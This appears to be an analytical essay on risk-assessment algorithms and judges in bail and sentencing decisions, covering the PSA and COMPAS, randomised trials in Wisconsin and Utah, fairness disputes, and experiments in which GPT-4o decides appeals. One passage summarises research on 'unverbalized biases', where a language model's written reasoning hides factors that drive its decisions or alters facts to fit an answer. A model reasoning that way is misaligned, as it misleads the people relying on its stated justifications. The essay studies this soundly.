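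The strength of this argument depends on the system. The PSA's points are the same everywhere, while judges, as Lovins and Magnuson point out, can differ widely even within one court system. The mug-shot study also casts doubt on the idea that human mistakes are familiar, since people who work with judges had not noticed the pattern. Hill is more persuasive about language models, because developers replace them often, and a court that has learned one version's weaknesses may not know the next one's.

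### Reasons as commitments

Stated reasons can also affect what people do next. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people who give a reason commit themselves to acting on it, and that others criticise them if they don't. A judge who gives a false reason for one ruling may therefore come to act on that reason in later ones.

Peters's evidence includes the "choice blindness" experiments, which philosophers usually cite to show that people do not know their own reasons. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants did not notice, and explained a choice they had not made. But when they later chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another experiment, researchers led people to believe they had taken the opposite side on a political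 question. Many still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

The software that explains black-box systems does not usually influence them in this way. If it attributes a prediction of reoffending to age when the system actually used ethnicity, the system will go on using ethnicity, and the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A judge who had cited age would be under some pressure to rule by age in the next case. Peters adds that an experienced judge's hunches may come from rules once learned consciously, although prejudices can become habits in the same way. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's.

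A judge's stated reasons create pressure to be consistent only if somebody remembers them. Lawyers can quote a published judgment back at the judge who wrote it, but they can do much less with a remark at a short bail hearing. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) notes that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons, or none at all. A fixed formula does not need this pressure, because it applies the same weights every time.

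### One bail ruling, explained three ways

Suppose a judge requires cash bail from Daniel and explains in two sentences that he missed a court date eight months ago and has another case pending, and that the judge is not satisfied he would return without bail. Daniel knows which facts the judge is prepared to defend in public. His lawyer can dispute them or argue that they do not justify bail. But neither Daniel nor his lawyer can tell how much weight the judge gave each fact, or whether the judge would have released a tidier defendant with the same record.

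If the ruling came from a published formula, Daniel could check the whole calculation. But the calculation wouldn't show that his score of 5 justifies bail, and nothing his lawyer said about his job or family could change the result.

A language model could write two pages that respond to the lawyer's points, apply the statute and explain why regular check-ins would not be enough. The lawyer could check every fact and citation, and the ruling might look more open than the judge's or the formula's, but it could still leave out what decided the case. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term "unverbalized biases" for factors that systematically influence a model's decisions but do not appear as justification in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. One example, based on a 2025 paper by Karvonen and Marks, is a hiring model that responds to subtle cues about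 applicants' demographic group but never mentions them. Biases can also distort the written reasoning, sometimes by altering facts to support the preferred answer.

In this respect, a model may be no better than the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, but it is much easier to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses language models to suggest factors that might matter, varies them in the input, and looks for those that affect the decision but are mostly left out of the written reasoning. This method needs no access to the model's inner workings. A court could run Daniel's file a thousand times with different names and neighbourhoods, whereas a judge cannot decide the same case afresh even twice. Spamann and Klöhn had to compare different judges, so their results cannot show whether any one of them was biased. Outsiders can run such tests only with access to the exact system the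 court uses, which a vendor may refuse by claiming trade secrecy.

Some philosophers conclude that transparency is the wrong goal. On their view, Daniel needs to understand why the ruling is correct, if it is, and an account of how the system produced it may not help. A formula might count his age because age correlates with something that matters, but knowing this would not tell him whether he should have to pay bail. A sound justification would tell him, even if the system had reached its answer in a different way.

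Plausible justifications can hide unequal treatment. A model might require cash bail from Black defendants who score 4 but from white defendants only if they score 5, and give a reasonable explanation each time. Defenders of this view reply that regular audits would expose the inconsistency, and that courts would need audits even if they could read the code. But Daniel has only his own ruling, so someone else would have to collect and compare the others. The proposal also relies on a human decision-maker who reads the justification and can reject it, and autonomous judging has none.

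### Opacity, scale and office

Opacity is only one of the grounds for holding machines to a stricter standard than judges, and it does not justify doing so in every case. The PSA, for example, is more open than a judge. The reasons a language model gives may be as unreliable as a judge's, but outsiders with access can test the model far more thoroughly.

Scale is a separate reason to demand more openness from machines, since one system can decide far more people's cases than one judge can. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. By that reasoning, a system that sets bail in hundreds of courts should face much more scrutiny than a single magistrate, because one error could recur in every court.

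The remaining ground for demanding more openness from machines is that they hold no office. Unlike a machine, a judge who errs can in principle be dismissed or disgraced. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to correct bad human motives, which machines lack, so the absence of penalties is no reason to demand more transparency. This reply treats accountability as only a matter of incentives. Judges seldom face penalties anyway, but because of their office, others can require them to respond. Judges Wingate and Neals, for instance, answered Senator Grassley's letters about their faulty orders. Publishing a formula does not give Daniel anyone like that to write to, but a law that made a named official answer for the formula's results would, even if the formula remained hard to understand.

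## Do algorithms judge risk better than judges do?

Publishing a formula does little for Daniel if the formula is wrong about people like him more often than a judge would be. But comparing the two is hard, because a court only finds out what happens to the defendants it releases.

### The New York bail study

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict misconduct before trial from recorded facts such as the defendant's age, charge and criminal history. The paper calls this misconduct "crime", but it was mainly failure to appear in court. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the algorithm built decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of earlier trees. New York bail suited the comparison because the law there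 required judges to decide a narrow question about risk, with little room for aims such as punishment.

When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court if released. Court records are misleading because jailed defendants have little chance to miss court. In the Pennsylvania records studied in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026), only 0.01% of defendants denied bail missed court, usually because they had escaped or died. Researchers also can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something the data omit.

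Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the differences between judges. Cases reached New York's judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers know what happened to the lenient judge's 90, and they can use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of them for jail. That leaves 80 people free, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions.

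In the simulations, the algorithm cut "crime" by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more "crime". It could do so while reducing racial disparities.

The judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk instead of jailing only the next riskiest people. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, releasing risky people who faced minor charges and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, which Kleinberg and colleagues trained to imitate the judges, did better than the judges did. This suggests that some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency, since the model applied their usual pattern to every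 case.

### What later work found

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk correctly but decided that jail would do more harm. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) raised this objection in a new analysis of the New York data, using a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method assumes that judges predict accurately, pursue their own aims and know some things that are not in the data. It then looks for decisions that even these assumptions cannot explain. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes.

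According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan found a clear gain from replacing judges with an algorithm in decisions where judges make systematic mistakes. This supports a weaker form of Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion. Whether it would be better to replace every decision depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone needlessly, compared with releasing someone who then misses court.

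The New York algorithm was also a research model, and the tools courts use are simpler. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that in Dane County, the PSA's recommendations would have been wrong more often than the decisions of judges alone, and would have imposed cash bail too often. The threshold the county chose for cash bail may have contributed to these errors, along with the statistics.

Existing tools rank people by risk only moderately well. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite covered six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. These tools gave a defendant who had the predicted outcome a higher risk score than one who did not about 64 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In laboratory experiments, members of the public sometimes predict as well as an algorithm and sometimes worse. They did unusually well in one experiment where they were told after each guess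 whether they were right, feedback that judges seldom get.

The problem of unseen outcomes returns whenever someone builds a new tool, because detained defendants also appear in the data that train it. Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling them in 90,732 Pennsylvania cases:

- count them all as people who would have appeared in court;
- count them all as people who would have failed to appear;
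- leave them out;
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them;
- give them the outcomes of similar defendants who were free.

Each method depends on an assumption that nobody can check, and the choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did. None of the models predicted well. Where the true outcome was known, its correlation with the prediction was only about 0.1 (1 is perfect). Although Daniel can dispute a missed court date in his own record, he could hardly dispute those that a programmer had assumed for other people.

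### How much judges differ

Judges, unlike a formula, may rule differently on the same recorded facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple rules could reproduce the decisions of 21 bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, using 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025. In each case, the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or set an amount of money for release.

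Manchanda and colleagues predicted the rulings of 21 magistrates using decision trees with at most five levels of questions, on matters such as age and pending cases. The best tree for each magistrate matched between 61% and 99% of rulings. After the researchers removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their best trees could predict, a tree matched at least 85% of the remaining rulings for 17 of the magistrates.

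Manchanda and colleagues read 100 of the removed cases and attributed all of them to "noise", meaning mistakes on forms, criminal records from other counties, and details that were not in the database. The last is a strange thing to call noise. For example, in two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, the judge granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the violence was worse. A bail hearing exists partly to bring out such differences. The researchers make a good case that much of a magistrate's work follows rules, but the cases they removed include some in which individual judgment mattered most. They do not propose replacing magistrates.

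The rules also varied between magistrates. The same magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The 76% figure is probably too high, because the researchers had already removed cases that broke a magistrate's own pattern. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite results 94% of the time, so whether Daniel, who is 22, goes free could depend on which of the two was on duty.

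Other courts show similar variation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random.

A famous study of parole decisions and meal breaks is weaker evidence. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to be heard last before a break. Favourable rulings also take longer, and Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that much of the pattern could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break.

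Formulas can be arbitrary too, since many different ones may fit the same data about equally well. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate models from the records of people leaving prison in Catalonia. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time. But for about 30% of people, at least one model disagreed with the others, so their prediction would depend on which model the prison service adopted. Earlier studies often found more disagreement, including in COMPAS data.

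### When the predicted event is rare

The public mostly wants bail to prevent violence, but few defendants are arrested for violence before trial. Suppose that 3% of defendants would be, and that a tool flags 60% of them as high risk while wrongly flagging 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 defendants, the results would be:

| | Later arrest for violence | No such arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
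| Flagged | 18 | 194 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 776 | 788 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 212 flags, or about 8.5%, are right. The tool wrongly flags roughly eleven people for each one it rightly flags.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how strong a tool would have to be to do better. The likelihood ratio is the share of true cases that a tool flags, divided by the share of other people it flags. In the example it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio:

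odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

If 3% of defendants are later arrested for violence, the odds are 3 to 97, and a flag that triples them raises them to 9 to 97, a probability of 8.5%. For a flag to be right half the time, it must multiply the odds by about 32 (97 divided by 3). If only 1% of defendants are later arrested for violence, it must multiply them by 99. Pollanen estimates that current tools multiply the odds by between 2 and 6. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves people in the same order of risk.

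In data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS flagged people who were later arrested for violence at about 4.3 times the rate of people who were not. Its violence flag was right 47% of the time, but 17.3% of the people had a later violent arrest, under a broader definition than usual. With the same ratio and a 3% rate of violent arrest, the flag would be right 12% of the time.

The 3% rate comes from released defendants, and those in jail may be more dangerous. Pollanen argues that even if the true rate were 6%, a tool would still need a ratio of about 16 for its flags to be right half the time. No law requires that level of accuracy, but federal law demands "clear and convincing" evidence of danger before detention, and federal judges surveyed put that standard at about 75% on average. At a 3% rate, meeting it would take a ratio of 97.

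These limits apply to judges as well. A judge who jails people as dangerous will usually be wrong unless she has evidence about 32 times as common among the truly dangerous as among other defendants. A long record is probably not strong enough evidence, though a credible threat against a particular witness might be. Pollanen does not measure how close judges come to this threshold. Flags can still be useful, because a flagged person in the example is almost three times as likely as the average defendant to be arrested for violence, which could justify closer supervision. Missed court dates and new arrests of any kind are much more common than violent arrests, so predictions of them are right more often.

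### The COMPAS fairness dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS risk scores in Broward County. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), the analysis found that the tool had a similar overall error rate for Black and white defendants. But among people who were not rearrested, it classified Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

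Both sides had a reasonable definition of equal treatment. ProPublica wanted people who stay out of trouble to face the same chance of a wrong flag, whatever their race, while the company wanted a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. When the groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect tool cannot in general satisfy both. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, and a tool that catches 60% of those who are later rearrested in each:

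| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not rearrested | 40% | 10% |

The flags are equally reliable for both groups, yet a person in Group A who would stay out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in Group B. Equalising those chances would make the flags less reliable for one group than for the other. A judge who sorted people into high and low risk would face the same conflict, but it is harder to see because courts do not usually record judges' predictions.

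In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute many researchers' conclusion that making risk tools fairer makes them less accurate and therefore sacrifices some public safety. They point out that researchers measure accuracy against rearrests, which depend on where and whom the police arrest. A tool designed to produce more equal results may therefore be less accurate at predicting arrests without being less accurate at predicting crime. They also found racial bias in the COMPAS data, and more of it in the output of common models.

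Pollanen uses an invented example to illustrate one way policing could have this effect. Two groups are equally likely to commit violence, but heavier policing has added more entries to the records of the second group's peaceful members. When the same tool flags someone, it is right 64% of the time in the first group and 11% of the time in the second.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue persuasively that a drop in measured accuracy does not prove a loss of safety. They also note that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested, which makes it hard to show that a fairer tool predicts crime better. Their argument is weaker for missed court dates, which courts record themselves. Singh and Castillo give separate evidence that a tool can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. They searched among models within 1% of the best one on their measure of error and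 found some whose error rates differed by no more than about five percentage points between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

### What accuracy leaves out

Even with a perfect forecast, someone would have to decide how many people it is worth jailing to prevent one missed court date or one assault. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that strict and lenient judges may prefer different errors, so their rulings can differ without either having misjudged the risk. At sentencing, a judge may also punish a serious crime severely even if the offender is unlikely to commit another.

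Data from Catalan prisons show that a single accuracy figure is not enough to compare ways of predicting reoffending. Prison staff there have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and courts consider the staff's evaluations in parole decisions. Singh and Castillo used data on 1,881 people released in 2019 to compare RisCanvi with a policy of giving each person the lowest score that any of their own models produced. RisCanvi classified 71.5% of these people correctly, and the new policy 71.2%. But RisCanvi missed 84% of those who later returned to prison for a new crime and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, while the new policy missed 31% and wrongly flagged 28%. The new policy would correctly flag about 290 more people who reoffended and wrongly flag about 300 more who did not. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong flag harms a prisoner and how much a missed reoffender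 harms a victim, which the data don't measure.

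## What happens when a judge decides with a risk score in hand?

In courts that use risk scores, the judge usually sees the score and then decides, although comparisons of judges with algorithms treat the two as rivals. Even an accurate score won't improve bail decisions if judges ignore it, and judges who know when to ignore a poor score will prevent most of the damage it could do. Researchers have tested how judges use the PSA in two randomised trials, one in Wisconsin and one in Utah.

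### The Wisconsin trial

Dane County ran its trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next. In both groups the judge had the arresting officer's sworn account, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the arrest or the defendant's job and family.

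The results so far cover 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with the formula's recommendations in both groups:

| Formula recommended | Judge chose | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
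| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| **Judge and formula agreed** | | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Judges who had not seen the recommendation still matched it 69.9% of the time, so most of the agreement in the other group was probably not obedience. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but in these counts that figure belongs to the judges who did not see them.)

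Judges with the printout overrode its recommendation in 24.5% of cases, and 162 of those 232 overrides were more lenient than the recommendation. Among people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, as it did for Daniel, 57% got a signature bond when the judge had no printout and 48% when the judge had one. When the formula recommended a signature bond, judges with the printout were more likely to give one. The two differences cancelled out, so there were 705 signature bonds in the cases with the printout and 705 in those without it.

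### Did the printout make judges more accurate?

A judge can err here by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest on a signature bond. As in the New York study, only the first kind of mistake appears in the records.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the randomisation to get around this problem. Chance decided which cases came with a printout, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If judges with the printout give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be requiring needless cash bail from fewer of them. Researchers can therefore calculate how much the printout changed the amount of needless bail without knowing the total in either group.

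In the trial's first report, by Imai and colleagues, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and had no new arrest when the judge had no printout, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge had one. On these counts, the printout reduced needless cash bail by about 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' estimates, which adjust for differences between cases and also cover missed court dates and violent arrests, show no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake. Seeing the recommendations also did not clearly make judges better at choosing when to override them.

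The first report also contains hints that the printout made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but had little effect on racial differences. Only about a fifth of the defendants were women, and Imai and colleagues call this evidence merely suggestive.

The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to estimate how it would have done. When a judge gave a signature bond, the researchers knew what happened next, even if the formula had recommended cash bail. When a judge required cash bail but the formula had recommended a signature bond, they did not know what would have happened under a signature bond. This applied to 89 people whose judge had no printout and 70 whose judge had one. For these people, they calculated the best and worst results the formula could have had. Randomisation narrowed the range, because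 an outcome unobserved in one group may be observed among similar people in the other.

For violent arrests, the formula made more mistakes than the judges even at the end of the range that favoured it. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied how bad a needless cash bail was compared with a mistaken release, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. The data never clearly favoured the formula, although for some outcomes and weightings they did not clearly favour the judges either. The best policy they found for new arrests was to show judges the PSA only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the defendant had a violence flag, but even that would have cut mistakes by only about one percentage point.

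### The Utah trial

The Utah trial was larger, with 9,855 people in four counties, and it assigned people to groups by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. The judges there ruled from paper files and were much harsher than the formula. The table is based on the figures in Imai and colleagues' *Triage Score*:

| Formula recommended | Judge chose | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
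|---|---|---|---|
| Release on own recognizance | Release on own recognizance | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release on own recognizance | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Something stricter | Release on own recognizance | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Something stricter | Cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| **Judge and formula agreed** | | 42.3% | 48.3% |

The PSA increased judges' agreement with its recommendations by about as much as in Wisconsin, but here nearly all of the change was towards leniency. Judges released 23.6% of defendants on their own recognizance with the PSA and 18.3% without it. They still overrode the formula in more than half of all cases. Judges who saw a recommendation for release required cash bail 72% of the time.

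It is hard to tell whether these harsh overrides were mistakes. When judges decided without the PSA, 14.0% of the people they required to post bail although the formula recommended release were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom both judge and formula would release. The judges may have noticed signs of danger in the officers' accounts. But cash bail can keep people in jail long enough to lose a job, which might make a later arrest more likely.

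### Counting the cost of intervening

Imai and colleagues propose the "triage score" to deal with this second possibility. Unlike a risk score, it also takes into account what will happen if the court intervenes. Suppose that a new arrest has a cost of 1, and that cash bail has a cost of 0.3 because of the harm it does to the defendant. These costs are invented, but they show what each choice would cost for the four groups of defendants from the first section:

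| Defendant | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would avoid arrest either way | 0 | 0.3 |
| Would avoid arrest only with bail | 1 | 0.3 |
| Would face arrest either way | 1 | 1.3 |
| Would face arrest only with bail | 0 | 1.3 |

Cash bail is the better choice only for cases in the second row, which a risk score can't identify. The framework can also include "regret", which counts a harsh decision as worse if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

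No one can know which row a particular defendant belongs to. Researchers can still estimate how much harm a way of deciding does on average, if they have accounted for everything that influenced both the judges' decisions and the outcomes. That assumption is usually hard to defend, but it is more believable in Utah, where Imai and colleagues had the same documents as the judges.

Imai and colleagues found that the more harm cash bail is assumed to do, the more the data supported giving judges the PSA, because judges who had it required cash bail less often. Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah therefore depends partly on how much harm cash bail does and how much weight a county gives that harm. They have not built a triage score that a court could use.

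### Kentucky and Virginia

Studies of whole states have followed judges for longer than the trials did, but without random assignment. Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011. The Intercept (2020), citing a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their old habits.

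Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites another study of Kentucky, by Alex Albright in 2019, as evidence that judges are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. In a comment that appears in Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, Stevenson said that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk if the defendant was white and higher risk if the defendant was Black. Two people with the same score may face different charges and evidence, so not every difference in treatment is bias. But a formula that gives both the same recommendation can't ensure equal treatment if judges override it more often for one group.

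Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to it, but that public safety did not detectably improve and incarceration did not detectably fall. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with high scores got longer sentences, people with low scores got shorter ones, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

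According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the Virginia study found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped to predict when judges would depart from the recommendation. Most of these characteristics were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. The study's simulation suggested that strictly following the recommendations would have led to less incarceration and slightly more reoffending. This result depends on the assumption that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat that assumption as a reason for caution.

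Leniency towards young offenders is not necessarily a mistake. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but many judges think it makes an offender less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac likewise suggest that judges had aims the algorithm was not designed to serve. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that use of the tool in sentencing varied widely and that judges were divided over whether to use it at all.

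### Which judges gain by overriding?

Averages can hide individual judges who are good at overriding the algorithm. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang looked for such judges in a sample of 62 bail judges, relying on the random assignment of cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of the judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse.

To find out why, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang searched the case reports for facts that the algorithm did not use, such as aggravating circumstances and the defendant's address. These facts helped predict the decisions of the better judges, who were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will miss court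 or commit a crime.

This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just 62 judges. It fits the usual argument for keeping a human involved, that a judge can see relevant facts a formula leaves out. But the worse judges could see those facts too, and they gave weight to the wrong ones.

### The wider evidence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence for this is often weak. They cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies in which the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If half of all defendants had been going to jail, that would bring the share down to about 39%, a sizable drop. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller. A later review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but it also found a shortage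 of good studies.

Laboratory experiments also suggest that people do not automatically follow algorithms. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight make bad tools look acceptable without correcting them. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that a human keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve whatever the system produces.

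He cites research showing that people who work with automated systems are bad at telling good advice from bad. Yet governments and vendors, he argues, point to the human when critics complain about errors. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, for example, accepted risk scores at sentencing on the ground that judges would use their discretion. Responsibility then falls on the person who made the final decision, and the people who chose and built the tool escape scrutiny.

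The high override rates in both trials don't refute Green, because he accepts that judges often depart from algorithms. He says that they typically do so in harmful ways, for instance by detaining people whom the tool would release. That may be true of Utah. In Wisconsin, however, most overrides spared someone cash bail, and judges did better than the formula would have done alone. Green's first step is therefore too sweeping. Whether overriding helps depends on the judge and on where the county has set the formula's threshold.

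The results from Dane County, Wisconsin, give more support to Green's second step. Judges there were about as accurate without the printout as with it, so they protected defendants from the formula's mistakes, but the county would have avoided those mistakes just as well by not using the formula. Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to publish evidence that the tool improves human decisions and to win public approval. Based on the accuracy results so far, Dane County could not have met the evidence requirement.

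Judges can also use a score to justify what they already want to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to make punitive decisions seem legitimate. Using a score this way makes the ruling look more objective than it is, even though the judge is not deferring to the machine.

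### Two ways for oversight to fail

The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the system gave no warning. Green's examples come mostly from outside the courts. London police, for instance, believed matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they really were.

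Suppose a clerk enters another man's missed court date in Daniel's record, and the judge requires bail without looking at where the score came from. To prevent this, a court could have judges write down a provisional decision before they see the score, and give them time to check the facts behind the score. It could also keep withholding the printout in a random share of cases, as Dane County did, to see how much the score influences rulings.

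The other failure is uninformed override, in which the judge departs from the recommendation for a reason that predicts nothing or that the score already includes. A judge might require bail for Daniel's neighbour because of an out-of-state address, even though the formula recommends release. More time with the file would not help much, because the judge has read it and drawn the wrong conclusion. The judge needs feedback on how people did after earlier overrides, although this would cover only the people whom judges released. The court also needs to compare overrides across judges and racial groups.

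Requiring judges to give reasons only when they override a risk score can reduce uninformed overrides, but it can also encourage automation bias by making agreement easier. In Dane County, such a rule might have discouraged the lenient overrides that saved people from needless bail. Requiring a short reason for every decision would avoid this problem, but it would add work to hearings that last a few minutes. Neither trial tested any of these safeguards. The evidence from American courts suggests that uninformed override is the more common problem there, though that could change with tools that judges trust more.

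### What a judge's signature guarantees

If a judge signs an order requiring cash bail from Daniel, a named official is responsible for it and a higher court can review it. The signature also means that the judge had the power to release him whatever the formula recommended. Dane County judges with the printout used this power, giving signature bonds to almost half of the people for whom it recommended cash bail.

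The signature does not guarantee that the judge checked the score, had a good reason for following or overriding it, or decided more accurately because of it. Daniel also cannot tell from the order whether he would have gone free if his case number had been odd. Researchers could detect the printout's influence only by comparing hundreds of rulings made with and without it.

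## Can language models apply the law as well as judges?

A language model can attempt the legal work that a risk score leaves to the judge. To test how well models do this work, researchers have given them case files that judges decided in earlier experiments.

### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, in which federal judges ruled on an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted the defendant, a senior officer, of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supported. He argued that the prosecution had to prove he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

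Spamann and Klöhn wrote four versions of the file. In two, the defendant was Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. In the other two, he was Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. For each defendant, one version included a precedent that required proof of specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the other included a precedent that did not, which favoured upholding it. Formalism means deciding by the legal rule alone, not by sympathy or policy. A formalist would respond to the precedent, although it was not binding, and ignore the defendant's character.

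Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began, 25 times on each version. They compared these 100 rulings with those of 31 judges and 91 law students. The differences and regression results in their paper imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

| Precedent favoured | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Remorseful | 40% | 91% | 100% |
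| Upholding | Unremorseful | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Remorseful | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unremorseful | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The defendant's character had swayed the judges, but it made little difference to the students or GPT-4o. Both the students and the model upheld more convictions when the precedent favoured doing so. Posner and Saran conclude that the model is a competent formalist and resembles the students more than the judges.

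GPT-4o followed precedent only partly, however. When the precedent favoured reversal, the model still upheld the conviction in 38 of 50 runs. This may reflect a bias towards upholding, since appeal courts uphold most rulings. Most of the gap between the judges and the model comes from one version of the file, which only ten judges saw. Judges also upheld the remorseful man's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him than when it didn't, which neither formalism nor sympathy explains.

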